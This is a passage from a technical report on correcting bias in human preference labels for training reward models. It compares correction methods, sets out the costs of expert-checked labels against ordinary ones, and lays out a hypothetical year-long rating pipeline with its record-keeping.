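| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β = 1 for every label | Accuracy with a separate β for each label |
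|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method worked where the judge detected the bias. With three biased labels for each correct one, accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points on all 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time. It improved by at most one point on the four that the judge detected less than 55% of the time.

A team needs to know a good deal about the bias beforehand. Horter and colleagues knew which biases their questions contained. They used 20 checked examples of each bias to find out where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those biases. They then used more questions with known answers to choose θ and k. A company that suspects confident wording biases its raters would need a similar set of checked comparisons.

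The method could also strengthen the raters' bias if the AI judge shares it. A judge that favors headings and bullet points, as most did in *Judging the Judges*, might treat a choice of the plainer response as the biased one. Horter and colleagues found that their method tolerated random noise in the judge's estimates, but random noise is a milder problem than a consistent error that matches the raters' bias. They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI system decides that people did not mean what they chose.

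Another approach estimates how well raters can judge each comparison. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjusted the Bradley–Terry model this way in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* and report that the resulting preference models weight factual accuracy more heavily than existing methods do. Horter and colleagues object that lowering β for a whole question also discounts the raters who got it right. On a hard medical question, for instance, it would discount the one doctor in the pool as much as everyone else. Lowering β can still help if the reward model learns the value of accuracy from easier questions and applies it to the hard ones.

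### A small checked set or a large stream

For the same money, a company could buy a few labels that experts have checked against sources or many ordinary ones. Suppose that 500 hours of work produce either 500 checked labels, at an hour each, or 20,000 ordinary ones, at 90 seconds each. Treat each label as a score with random noise of 1 point, plus a shared bias of 0.1 points for checked labels and 0.5 for ordinary ones. The table uses the formula for mean squared error from the beginning of the report to calculate the typical error when the company needs a separate estimate for each of several topics:

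| Topics | Checked labels only | Ordinary labels only | Ordinary labels corrected with the checked set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The checked set is much better for answering a single general question, such as how much credit confident wording deserves. If separate estimates are needed for 500 topics, the checked set has only one label per topic, so the ordinary labels give better estimates despite their bias.

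The last column combines the two, which costs twice as much. Ordinary raters also score the 500 checked items, and the company subtracts the average difference between their scores and the checked ones from all their other scores. This assumes the bias is the same for every topic. If raters trust confident medical answers far more than confident cooking advice, a single correction will be too small for medicine and too large for cooking, and the company will need checked items for both.

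A fixed checked set also becomes less useful over time. Meta's labels lost much of their predictive value within a month, so a set that suited one version of a model may be of little use for the next. The strongest argument for a continual stream is that it covers the responses the current model writes, but its errors can grow along with the data. It is reasonable to use the stream for coverage and have experts measure its bias, checking some new items for each new version of the model.

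### One pipeline over a year

The plan below is for a hypothetical company with 60 raters who together compare 6,000 pairs of responses a week. The company trains a new version of its model every three months and suspects that its raters trust confident wording too much. No published study seems to have tested a complete plan like this on preference raters, so the last column gives the basis for each step.

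| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Fact-checkers write 600 reference items | Inference |
| Weeks 1 and 6 | Half the raters train in week 1 and half in week 6 | Experiments on other kinds of judgment |
| Every week | Raters receive accurate feedback on a few items | Experiments that gave feedback on every item; inference for occasional feedback |
| Each new model version | Fact-checkers write new reference items and keep some old ones | Meta's records of how quickly labels age; inference for the details |
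| Every three months | Raters repeat the training | Experiments with follow-ups of 8 and 12 weeks; inference for the interval |
| When raters join | New and existing raters judge the same 300 comparisons | Inference, partly from exam marking |
| When a test shows drift | Fact-checkers relabel a random sample of old comparisons | Inference |

The people who write reference answers should have time to look things up, and should not be senior raters who earned promotion by agreeing with others. Two of them use sources to answer each item independently, and a third person examines the sources if they disagree. Dropping every disputed item would be simpler, but it would leave mostly easy items, which are least likely to reveal a shared error. If each item takes an hour of work in total, a set of 600 takes 600 hours. That adds less than 1% to the 90,000 hours worked by sixty raters at 30 hours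 a week for 50 weeks.

The company sets aside 300 items for tests and never gives feedback on them. In half of these, the more confident response is right. It uses the other 300 for practice, with about the same mix of good and bad responses as ordinary work, because people can keep applying a standard they learned on one mix after the mix changes.

Delaying training for half the raters creates the comparison that Badawi and colleagues lacked. All raters take the same test in week 5, when only half have been trained. With 30 raters in each half and 50 test items per rater, the company could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points, assuming that answers from the same rater correlate at 0.05, as in the earlier sample-size example. The drawback is that 30 untrained raters label data for five weeks, but the company can mark those labels for checking later.

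When the model is updated, scores on the old reference items show whether the raters have changed. If those scores hold steady while scores on items from the new version fall, the model's errors have become harder to catch. But the old items become less reliable as raters remember or discuss them. The company can check for this by comparing experienced and new raters on both the old items and newly written items of the same kind. If the experienced raters do better only on the old items, they have probably memorized some answers.

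Suppose that 15 raters leave and 15 join in month 4. The new raters take the test in their first few days, before they have talked much with colleagues. For two weeks, they and the existing raters judge the same 300 comparisons, mixed in with their other work. New raters should learn from the reference items rather than from an experienced rater's verdicts, which could pass on an error that the experienced raters share.

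Regular checks should continue after this overlap. Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *I Code or AI Code* that large projects that score classroom teaching have to keep recalibrating their observers to keep them consistent. This practice is established in that field, but it does not show how often preference raters would need recalibration.

**Records.** For each label, the company saves:

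- the rater, the date and the time taken
- the order of the two responses and the label's place in the session
- the versions of the model, the guidelines and the question
- the training and feedback the rater had received by then
- the original choice, any later revision and who made it

The wording of the question belongs on the list because rewording it can change people's choices, as in the van game. If the company keeps the original choice after a revision, it can also measure what the review changed.

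Suppose a test in September shows that raters have become more willing to accept confident falsehoods since March. The company has collected about 156,000 labels in those six months and cannot check them all. Fact-checkers start with a random sample of 400 from each month to find out when the change began and which topics it affected. The company can correct for the bias statistically if it is similar across topics, but if it is concentrated in medical questions, relabeling those comparisons may be enough.

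It is tempting to recheck only the labels that favor the confident response, but this can create the opposite bias. Take 1,000 old comparisons, with the confident response better in 500 of them. Raters wrongly chose the confident response in 100 comparisons and wrongly chose the plain one in 20. The fact-checkers make random mistakes on 10% of the comparisons they relabel:

| | Wrong labels that favor the confident response | Wrong labels that favor the plain response |
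|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100 | 20 |
| After rechecking only labels that favor the confident response | 10 | 68 |
| After rechecking all 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Rechecking only one side leaves 78 wrong labels, compared with 100 after a full recheck, but most of the 78 favor the plain response. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize confidence. The 100 errors left after a full recheck are split evenly between the two styles, so they add noise but no bias toward either.
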